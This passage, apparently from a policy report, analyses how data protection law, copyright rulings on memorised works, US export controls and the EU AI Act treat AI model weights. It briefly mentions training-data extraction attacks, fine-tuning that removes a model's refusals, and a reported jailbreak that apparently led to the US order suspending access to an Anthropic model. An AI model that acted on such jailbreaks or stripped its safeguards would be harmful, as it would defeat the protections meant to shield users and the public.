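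Retraining a model without someone's data protects that person more reliably, but Borkar and colleagues found that removing some people's details can lead a model to memorise details of others. The developer would therefore have to test the whole model again after each round of removal.

### French guidance and the EU Court's ruling

France's data protection authority, CNIL, published guidance in July 2025 on when the GDPR applies to a model. A developer that trains a model on personal data has to analyse whether the model is anonymous and, in most cases, test it against extraction attacks. CNIL also says that the use of a system containing a non-anonymous model may fall outside the GDPR if safeguards make extraction by users very unlikely, even though the model on its own remains covered. This could help organisations that reach a model only through a well-protected service. It probably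 would not help the hospital, which holds the weights itself.

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same coded data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which did not have the key. The Court held that because the SRB could identify the commenters, it should have told them when it collected their data that Deloitte might receive the data.

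The hospital might argue that it, too, has no means of identifying the people in the weights. This would be plausible for a passage about an unnamed patient, but much weaker if a model reproduces a person's name and address together, since the hospital then needs no key. Even if the hospital could not identify anyone, a developer that publishes weights, and so discloses them to everyone, would not necessarily escape its duties. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* points out that an organisation that discloses coded data must consider whether the recipient can identify people, and it recommends that the law cover later recipients as well.

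### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this relative approach into the GDPR through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person it concerns. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) supports this approach, arguing that the law should ask whether the particular organisation holding the data can realistically identify someone. In a February 2026 press release, *Digital Omnibus*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor said the Commission's definition went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly narrow the protection of individuals.

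The member states sided with them. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that governments agreed a joint position on October 21, 2026 that keeps the existing definition. The EDPB's test for weights remains in place for now. The final talks cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and Stroebele Romero (2026) wrote in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* earlier that month that the camps there were far apart.

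The governments also want to make it easier to rely on legitimate interest for AI. *AI* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, warns that companies could then use almost any personal data for AI without meaningful new safeguards. The governments present the change as a clarification that preserves appropriate safeguards. If the final law is close to noyb's reading, authorities will find fewer cases of unlawful training, and organisations like the hospital will have to deal with a developer's breach less often. The weights could still contain personal data, though, and people could still have rights over them.

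For sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, the Commission's proposal compromises between regulating weights and regulating outputs. A developer that finds such data in its model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and prevent its disclosure to third parties. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Commission's example of memorised data that a developer could remove only by "re-engineering" the model.

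A company with a closed model could meet the alternative duty with filters. The developer of an open-weight model could not prevent disclosure this way, because everyone who downloads the weights also receives the data in them. If the developer knows that sensitive data remain, the proposal would therefore seem to require it to remove them before publishing the weights, or not to publish. A developer that discovers the data only after publication could not fully comply.

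The European Law Institute suggests a wider version of the same compromise, covering all personal data and most rights over them. Where immediate removal would take disproportionate effort, developers could use filters and delete the data in the model's next major revision. They would also pass the filters on to other operators and, as far as reasonably possible, ensure that these operators use them. This is practical for a hosted service, but not for weights that people have downloaded, because they can keep using them without the filters.

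## Copyright courts in Munich and London on copies inside weights

Copyright law, like data protection law, raises the question of whether a model's weights contain protected material. Authors have the exclusive right to copy their works, and EU law extends that right to copies made "by any means and in any form". If the weights hold a song or a photograph, the weights file is a copy of it, and anyone who duplicates or distributes the file may need the author's permission.

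Two courts ruled a week apart in November 2025 on whether model weights contain copies of protected works, and they reached opposite results. On November 4, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model from the British company Stability AI, were not an "infringing copy" of photographs owned by the picture agency Getty Images. On November 11, the Munich Regional Court I held that OpenAI's language models contained the lyrics of nine German songs.

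### The lyrics in OpenAI's models

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The songs in the case included "Atemlos", "Männer" and "Über den Wolken", according to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling Of The Munich Regional Court (GEMA V OpenAI)*. *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes how simple questions were enough to make ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the lyrics word for word.

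OpenAI replied that its models do not store or copy specific data and that their settings only reflect what they have learnt, SpaceDaily reported. The judges rejected this because they thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the model's output to match them by coincidence. The law firm CMS explains in *GEMA vs. OpenAI* that the songs existed only as probability values spread across many weights, but this made no difference to the judges because the model could produce recognisable lyrics. A CD is similar, since nobody can read the music on it without a player.

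The Munich court found two infringements, one in the weights and one in the chatbot's answers. Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that OpenAI was also responsible for the answers, because a user who types a simple prompt does not become liable for the result. The court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringements and disclose information, and left the amount of damages for later.

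OpenAI had also relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them automatically for patterns and trends. The judges agreed that the exception covers the copies a developer makes when assembling training data. But according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, they held that it does not cover a song that stays in the finished weights, because that copy serves no further analysis.

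Commentators disagree about what the Munich judgment allows developers to do. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, writes that the exception does not apply to the training process itself. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as allowing training as long as it does not lead to memorisation. Even the second reading leaves developers in a difficult position, because they can measure what a model has memorised only after training it.

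Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticises the Munich court for treating a statistical representation of patterns as a copy, pointing out that nobody can open the weights and read a song. The same chamber answered a similar objection in July 2026, when GEMA won a case against the American music generator Suno over six songs. The chamber compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 file, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Both formats discard part of the original, but people still regard the result as a copy. The comparison works well for a song that a model can reproduce almost in full, but it is of little help with the many works of which a model has kept only a trace.

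The Suno judgment also goes further than the one against OpenAI. According to Conventus Law, the court treated offering the model as a communication to the public, separate from the outputs. If offering a hosted model, as Suno does, is enough, publishing the weights for download would seem to be an even clearer case.

### Stable Diffusion as an imported article

Getty's original case against Stability AI was much broader, claiming that the company had infringed its copyright by training on its photographs and by producing images that resembled them. Getty had dropped both claims by the end of the trial. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* reports that Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in the UK. Stability had also blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images.

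That left a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns people who deal in infringing goods that someone else has made. A person can be liable for importing such goods, possessing them in the course of business or distributing them, provided they know or have reason to believe that the goods are infringing copies. Parliament had pirated books and records in mind. An imported article also counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, and Getty built its argument on this rule:

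1. A weights file is an article.
2. Downloading it from a foreign server imports it into the UK.
3. Making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, because the training software copies photographs in order to learn from them.
4. The file is therefore an infringing copy, whatever it contains.

The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that an article can be intangible, so the law on imported goods can apply to a downloaded file (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she did not accept that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy, because in her view an infringing copy has to be a copy. An English court had held in 2004 that a memory chip in a games console was an infringing copy while it briefly held part of a game, but the weights had never held a photograph, even briefly. Training had changed them, but they were only the product of the patterns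 the model had learnt.

Getty won a small part of its case. The judge found limited infringement of its trade marks because some of the images Stable Diffusion generated carried versions of Getty's watermarks. That finding concerned outputs and did not depend on whether the weights were a copy.

### Evidence, pleadings and law

The judgments contradict each other less than their results suggest, because much of the difference comes from what the claimants argued. GEMA tried to prove that the lyrics were in the weights, while Getty did not claim that its photographs were. The High Court therefore never had to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. An English judge who saw a model reproduce song lyrics could find a copy in the weights without departing from the Getty judgment, although Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*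 presents the rulings as opposed.

The courts also had different evidence. The Munich judges could compare the chatbot's answers with the lyrics line by line, whereas the technical evidence in London suggested that the weights did not contain copies. According to the High Court's judgment, the training data for Stable Diffusion took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes. This makes the data about 64,000 times as large as the weights. If the space were divided in proportion to file size, a 100-kilobyte photograph would get about 1.5 bytes, less than two letters of text need.

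This calculation proves that the weights cannot hold all the photographs, but they could still hold some, because a model need not divide its space equally among them. Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They picked the 350,000 images that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data, generated 500 pictures from each image's caption and found about a hundred near-identical copies. That is a tiny share, but it still matters to the photographers whose images were copied.

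The remaining legal difference is over what counts as a copy. The Munich court's test is whether a work can be recovered in recognisable form. The High Court described weights as learned patterns, which could be read to mean that they can never be copies, but the judge was writing about a model that nobody had accused of storing works. She was also interpreting a British rule on imports that has no direct counterpart in the GEMA case.

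### Memorised books in Llama

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured how much text from well-known books is in published weights, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They divided each book into overlapping 100-token passages, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and multiplied the probabilities of the next 50 to find how likely the model was to reproduce them word for word. That likelihood reaches 50% only if the model gives each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average. A reader with a good sense of style could guess some of the words in a novel, but not fifty in a row at that rate. Mondaq reports a similar pattern from the Munich case, where the probabilities of tokens in memorised text were often close to 100%.

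Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B passed the 50% mark for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4% for an earlier Llama model of similar size. Given only the book's opening line, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost the whole text. Its figure for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, was 0.13%. The researchers found that even the largest models had not memorised most of the books they tested.

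For the same file, these results fit the Munich court's reasoning in the case of Harry Potter and the High Court's in the case of *Sandman Slim*. They also show that a file's size is little help in deciding whether it contains a copy of a book, since the first Harry Potter book takes up less than half a megabyte as plain text, while Llama's weights take up about 140 gigabytes. An author who suspects that a closed model has memorised a book usually cannot make such calculations and has to rely on prompts, which the operator may block.

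### The appeals and the EU Court

Neither judgment is final. In December 2025, Smith allowed Getty to appeal her decision on secondary infringement. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* explains that the main issue is whether an infringing copy must contain a copy. Her order also records that she had not ruled on the abandoned claims, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was to hear the case in November 2026, when Getty would ask it to find Stability liable. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

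TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* described an appeal as almost certain, but no higher court seems to have decided the case. Suno can appeal its own case to the Munich Court of Appeal.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) could settle the matter for all member states, but its first case on generative AI may not. The Hungarian news-site publisher Like Company sued Google because the Gemini chatbot had used its articles. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the judges, recommended that they answer only the questions about the chatbot's replies. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He added that the mining exception generally permits training, according to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

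When a user asks about the news, Gemini searches the web, retrieves articles and bases its answer on them, so the replies at issue do not depend on memorisation. Szpunar would let chatbots report the facts in an article. In his view, a reply can infringe the publisher's rights if it reuses the wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot got past a paywall to reach the article. The provider would be responsible if such copying was part of its business model or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against it.

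A company that runs a chatbot can comply with this output-based approach by changing the software around the model. Szpunar also discusses the trained model itself, but in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) he warns that some of his views on training are provisional. If the judges follow his advice and leave the training questions aside, courts in Munich and elsewhere will still have to decide for themselves whether weights can be copies.

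### If a weights file is a copy

These rulings protect authors, and neither the Munich court nor the High Court considered whether a model was dangerous. Copyright covers the wording of a text, not the facts in it, so a model could give detailed help with a chemical weapon without infringing copyright. A harmless model that had memorised a pop song might still be illegal to distribute. The rulings matter for safety because they decide whether a weights file counts as a copy. If it does, the law already restricts making, holding and distributing it, however it is used.

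Suppose a company in Munich downloads an open-weight model that has memorised the lyrics of "Atemlos" and uses it only to sort invoices. On the Munich court's reasoning, the download puts another copy of the lyrics on the company's server, and the site that hosts the model makes them available to the public. The company and the site could both be infringing copyright even if nobody has ever asked the model for a song. Under a rule on outputs, only someone who ran the model and obtained the lyrics would risk infringing, and a filter could block the lyrics.

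Getty's argument would lead to a different set of duties again:

| What someone does | Munich court: a copy if the work can be recovered | High Court: not a copy | Getty's appeal: infringing because of how it was made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads weights for private use | May infringe, unless an exception for private copying applies | Does not infringe | Does not infringe as an import |
| Downloads weights for a business | May infringe | Does not infringe | Infringes if the business knows or should know |
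| Hosts weights for others | May infringe | Does not infringe | May infringe as distribution, with the same condition |
| Runs the model and gets a protected text | Output may infringe | Output may infringe | Output may infringe |

Getty's theory would cover many more models than the Munich court's, because it doesn't depend on what anyone can extract from them. Most leading developers have trained on copyrighted material, and Britain's text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research. A British company could then need to know how a Chinese or American developer had trained a model before downloading its weights. The knowledge requirement would protect some companies at first, but probably not after a well-publicised judgment against the developer.

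Rights holders would also have practical means of enforcement that safety regulators often lack. EU law generally shields hosting sites from liability for what their users upload until the sites learn that it is illegal. GEMA could therefore notify a site such as Hugging Face that a model contains its members' lyrics, and the site would have to remove the file quickly or risk liability. Copies already downloaded would remain, as they would after an erasure order under data protection law.

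Both tests would also be hard to apply to modified models. Fine-tuning can make memorised text harder or easier to obtain, so under the Munich test each of the 170,000 models derived from Qwen might have a different status. Under the Getty test, someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on their own drawings has not copied any of Getty's photographs, and it is unclear whether making the new file would include the training that Stability did years earlier.

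A company that runs a closed model has simpler options. Under the Munich ruling it would still be holding a copy, but it could buy one licence from GEMA, or retrain the model and delete the old weights. The developer of an open-weight model would need a licence that also covered everyone who downloaded it, which a collecting society might refuse to grant or might price higher than the developer could afford. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, a group of copyright scholars warns that a rash decision in the Like Company case could push Europe towards AI offered as a service, mostly by non-European multinationals, without settling whether creators have consented or how they should share in the revenue.

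## US export controls on weights in 2025 and on model access in 2026

Copyright law can restrict a weights file because of the works it contains, but export law is a more natural tool for safety because it covers who can obtain a technology and what they might do with it. The US Commerce Department has used export law on AI models twice. In January 2025 it issued a rule on where companies could send the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the next administration declined to enforce it. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two hosted models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer in response.

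### Control number 4E091

American exporters of sensitive goods, software or technology have to check them against the Commerce Control List, which is kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and gives each type of item a number. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added number 4E091 for the weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Most of the rule dealt with the advanced chips needed to train such models, but controls on chips alone would not have stopped a foreign buyer or thief from obtaining a finished model.

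BIS chose to control weights because they are the hardest part of a model for others to replace. Developers often publish a model's design, and competitors can work out much of the rest, but the design is useless without trained weights. Competitors would need thousands of advanced chips for several months to train their own. BIS also said that someone who has the weights can remove safeguards more easily. It worried that a single leak could be permanent, since a terrorist group that obtained the file might keep the model's full capabilities and pass copies to others.

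The rule placed no new restrictions on hosted models. A user in India or Brazil could keep using the most advanced American model through an app or an application programming interface (API). BIS expected this to spread the benefits of AI while the weights stayed secure. It also hoped that delaying the spread of weights abroad would give developers time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards.

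### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

BIS used training compute as its measure of capability. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 500 billion weights would reach the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶

Training a model with 27 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would use only about a sixtieth of the computation set as the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that controlling models below the threshold would have achieved little, because companies around the world already stored them and foreign suppliers offered them. Government experts expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS acknowledged that better measures of capability might become available and promised to consider them.

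The count included fine-tuning. BIS also tried to close a loophole that would let a developer train one large model, use it to generate training text, and train a second model on that text with far fewer operations. If more than 10% of the second model's training used unpublished text from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate the text. If the first model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. For example, if the first model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations and the second took 3 × 10²⁵, neither would reach the threshold alone, but the second would count as having used at least 1.1 × 10²⁶ and so would need a licence.

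### Which companies could receive weights

The licence requirement applied to exports of these weights to every country. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 allies and partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in those 19 places could receive weights under a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, without applying for permission each time. They could also store the weights in a third country, though not in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A French company could therefore have kept the weights in a secure data centre in Brazil. BIS would normally have refused a Brazilian company a licence, even for its office in Paris.

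US export law can also treat the release of technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The rule exempted permanent employees of companies based in the 19 places, so an Indian engineer at a Californian developer could have kept working with the weights.

BIS extended the rule to weights made abroad if the developer had used chips or computers covered by US export controls. A Norwegian company that trained a sufficiently large closed model on Nvidia chips in Oslo would have needed an American licence to send it to a Singaporean company, even if it had first fine-tuned the model or rounded its weights on other hardware. BIS would have had difficulty detecting a transfer between two foreign companies, since they can send weights over an ordinary internet connection.

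### Secure storage and the warning to cloud providers

The licence exception set security conditions for the data centres that would hold the weights. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the regulatory text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Operators had to meet the US government's strictest general standard for civilian cloud services and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. They also needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes, and the server rooms could not have windows. People with unescorted access had to pass background checks, which excluded anyone who had worked for the Chinese government or military.

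The operator had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If someone could extract the weights within six months at the permitted speed, the operator could allow access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, and copying them in six months requires a speed of about:

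(2 × 10¹²) bytes ÷ (1.58 × 10⁷) seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

Most home broadband connections are faster than that, so few ordinary connections to the weights would have been exempt from this condition. The security conditions would have made theft harder for both foreign spies and dishonest employees. But they applied only to weights stored abroad, so they did not protect weights that a developer kept in the United States.

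In "red flag 28", BIS also warned cloud companies that if they helped train a model above the threshold for a customer headquartered outside the 19 places, there was a substantial risk that the customer would take the weights abroad without a licence. The cloud company was to ask about the customer's plans and, if necessary, apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. Otherwise, it might be helping the customer break the law. Cloud companies were a practical place to intervene because a training run of that size needs thousands of chips, and the company renting them out would be unlikely to miss it.

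### The exemption for published technology

American export controls generally do not apply to published technology or software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. An American scientist may post a paper on a public website, for example. The same exemption lets a developer upload model weights without a licence, even though people in China can then download them.

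Despite the exemption, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has kept controls on some published encryption software and on certain files for 3D-printing firearms that people post online. It could have tried to treat model weights the same way, although that would have raised a free-speech question. BIS gave practical reasons for deciding against this in 2025. No open-weight model was known to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, and the best ones were less capable than the best closed models. Small research groups used open weights to study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, and small firms had built leading translation apps with them. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep monitoring them.

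Under the exemption, a developer might need a licence to send weights to one university in India but not to publish them worldwide. BIS could accept this because leading developers had commercial reasons to keep their best weights secret. A company without those reasons, such as a Chinese developer trying to win users abroad, could train on American chips and avoid the control by releasing the weights. A model whose licence terms forbid redistribution might not count as published, but most popular open-weight models permit it.

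### How open models affected the control of closed ones

BIS also exempted closed models that were no more advanced than the best open-weight one, because a hostile government would have no reason to steal a model when it could download a better one. In practice, the threshold was the larger of two numbers:

threshold = max(10²⁶, N)

N is the number of training operations needed, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model on a range of common benchmarks. If a new open-weight model raised N to 3 × 10²⁶, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer need a licence. A company could use official guidance to work out whether its model was exempt, or ask BIS.

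The text added that N should not fall when training methods improved, so that companies could rely on an exemption once they had it. Any developer, including one in China, could raise N by publishing a strong model. The best open-weight models are now only a few months behind closed ones on some benchmarks, so 4E091, if it were in force, would probably cover only the newest closed models.

The comparison also had a weakness, because it measured operations rather than capability. A company with efficient secret methods could have used fewer than N operations to train a model better than any open one, and its weights would have been exempt. BIS itself cited secret methods as one reason closed models were ahead.

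Models built on published weights were exempt as well, unless the additional training exceeded a generous allowance:

allowance = max(2.5 × 10²⁵, 25% of N)

The rule's explanatory section gives the first number as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulatory text has 2.5 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model with 27 billion weights on 100 million tokens takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the allowance. Only an organisation with a very large cluster of chips could exceed the allowance, and it could still avoid the control by publishing the resulting model.

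The purpose of the fine-tuning made no difference under 4E091, so developers could export a model with its refusals removed as freely as one trained to speak Swahili. This fit BIS's aim of protecting scarce capabilities, since the original model was already available to everyone, but it meant that the control did almost nothing to limit harmful downstream modification.

### The decision not to enforce the rule

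Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, including the licence requirement for weights. Two days before the deadline, BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule. An update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

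These objections seem to apply mainly to the chip controls, which would have capped how much computing power most countries could buy. Relatively few companies had closed models large enough to fall under 4E091. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists options for a replacement, including a worldwide licensing system without tiers of countries and targeted controls on places where smugglers trade in chips. No replacement for the weight control seems to have followed.

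BIS had said it would formally repeal the rule with a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. In July 2026, the Federal Register's record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) still listed it as effective from January 13, 2025, next to an agenda entry headed "Rescinding". 4E091 therefore appeared to remain in the regulations unenforced, although AGORA already describes the rule as defunct. A later administration could start enforcing it, so a cautious exporter might still want legal advice.

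BIS dropped the rule before the compliance date, so there is no evidence of how well a licence requirement for weights would have worked. Nobody knows how many companies would have applied or whether officials could have detected a secret transfer.

### The order of June 12, 2026

A year later, the Commerce Department restricted access to a model that people could use but not download. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026 (Brennan Center, 2026). On June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

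Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day but kept its older ones running. The provider of a hosted service can often tell which country a request comes from but does not normally know the user's citizenship, so it cannot normally distinguish a German student in Boston from an American one. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, and Anthropic may not know their names. It had no time to build a system that asked users for passports. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

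Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and it describes the order as unprecedented. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) says the order was meant to prevent foreign nationals from using the models.

The department partly lifted the restrictions in late June and removed the rest on June 30. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department had reviewed the national security concerns and that Anthropic had worked with the government. Access began to return on July 1, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

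### The government's reasons and the objections

The government had concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with them had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to the AI newsletter Transformer, the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards (*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*).

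If a jailbreak gave users access to dangerous hacking abilities, the government had a serious reason to act quickly. Limiting the order to foreigners makes less sense as a safety measure, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. Export law probably explains the limit, since it gives the government power over foreign access and not over AI safety in general.

Anthropic objected that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Without those details, a company can hardly tell which flaw to fix or show that it has fixed it. Transformer called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. It also criticised the disruption to customers already using the models, and found it hard to tell whether the administration was acting on safety concerns or trying to harm a company it disliked.

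Another objection is that the government used export law for a purpose it was not designed for. Customers of a hosted model receive only its outputs, and BIS had previously advised that giving foreign customers the use of computing power was not in itself an export. But an output can contain controlled technology. The Commerce Control List already covers technology for developing "intrusion software", with exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, so a model that helped a foreign user write such software might export controlled technology. That argument could justify blocking certain outputs, but the June order also blocked foreign customers from using Fable 5 for unrelated tasks such as translation.

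### A rule about files and an order about users

The AI Diffusion Rule restricted model weights but not hosted services. The June order was more like an output-based rule because it controlled who could use a service, although it did not distinguish between dangerous and harmless outputs.

| | AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | Order to Anthropic (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Where companies could send or store weights | Who could use hosted models |
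| Models covered | Closed models above a compute threshold | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Companies in allied countries | Could receive weights if they stored them securely | Foreign staff lost access |
| Foreign employees of US developers | Could work with the weights | Had to lose access |
| Ordinary users abroad | Could use hosted models | Lost access |
| Notice | Four months | None |
| Explanation | 41 pages in the Federal Register | No specific details in the letter |
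| Result | BIS did not enforce it | Anthropic switched off both models |

The order was quick and effective because Anthropic controlled every copy its customers were using. The company could disable the models within hours and restore them once the government was satisfied. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, it could have stopped its own service three days later but not the copies on other people's computers. The Diffusion Rule would not have prevented that release, because it exempted published weights.

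The Diffusion Rule addressed a different danger, the theft of model weights. Its 2025 security conditions would have reduced this risk for weights stored abroad. The June order applied to customers, so it did not make the weights any safer and would have no effect on a foreign intelligence service that had already stolen them. The two measures could therefore complement each other. A government might require secure storage for the weights of a powerful closed model and also keep the power to suspend access to the service if testers discover a dangerous flaw.

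The 2025 rule's controls on models would have burdened law-abiding people much less than the June 2026 order did. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to add about 800 official submissions, including those for chips, and ordinary users would have noticed nothing. The June order took two models away from every customer, including Americans. Its scope was also hard to justify by the risk, since it treated a hospital in Canada the same as a military laboratory in China.

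### The voluntary testing framework

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the order instructed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which AI companies would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The government could then look for dangerous abilities while the developer still controlled the weights and no customers depended on the model.

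The order describes the framework as voluntary and does not create a licensing system. The law site Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress, and the order does not rely on any statute for this. It expects courts would quickly block any attempt to require permits without that authority. The order also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can voluntarily work together to fix software vulnerabilities.

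On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had faced consequences for losing the government's trust after releasing a model. Stratfor warned that such measures could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad.

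The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). De Mooy calls it "secretive". Without the text, outsiders cannot check which tests the government runs or what result would lead it to oppose a release.

### Whether a licensing system now exists

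The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice and calls the framework voluntary "in name only". A developer may be free to skip the tests, but the government has shown that it can use export law to take a model off the market. A developer that expects this has a strong reason to ask for approval first.

The main argument against this view is that a developer can still release a model without breaking any licensing law. It could also challenge an export order in court, where the government would have to defend its unusual use of the law. But a lawsuit takes months, and the company loses customers while its model is offline. Anthropic got its models back online in less than three weeks by working with the government. Other companies will probably decide that cooperating is safer, so the pressure can work even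 if a court would eventually find the order unlawful.

For the leading developers of closed models, the government's current power to influence a release can fairly be called a licensing system, though it lacks several features of an ordinary one, such as published criteria and a clear right of appeal. These features matter for safety as well as fairness. If developers knew the tests and the required results, they could design their safeguards accordingly, and outside researchers could point out dangers the government had missed.

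The framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It depends on cooperation between the government and American developers. American officials can ask OpenAI to delay a release, but they have little influence over a Chinese company that has decided to publish its weights. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", which are both Chinese models.

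The US government can regulate American developers of open-weight models, and testing these models before release would be especially useful because developers cannot withdraw them afterward. The administration leaves open models out and applies its closest scrutiny to models that their developers can still switch off. BIS made a similar choice in 2025, when the best open-weight models were further behind closed ones. The gap has since narrowed, and some American politicians and companies have proposed restricting published weights.

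## The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models and those who modify them

The EU's AI Act covers open-weight models, which the American testing framework leaves out. The Act has been in force since August 2024 and has separate rules for models and systems. The rules for models apply when a developer places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whatever people use it for. The rules for systems depend on the use, so a program that ranks job applicants is subject to stricter rules than one that recommends films, even if both run on the same weights.

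The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding effect. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's rough test is whether the model was trained using more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A chess program does not count, however much computing power its developer used. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the 10²³ threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

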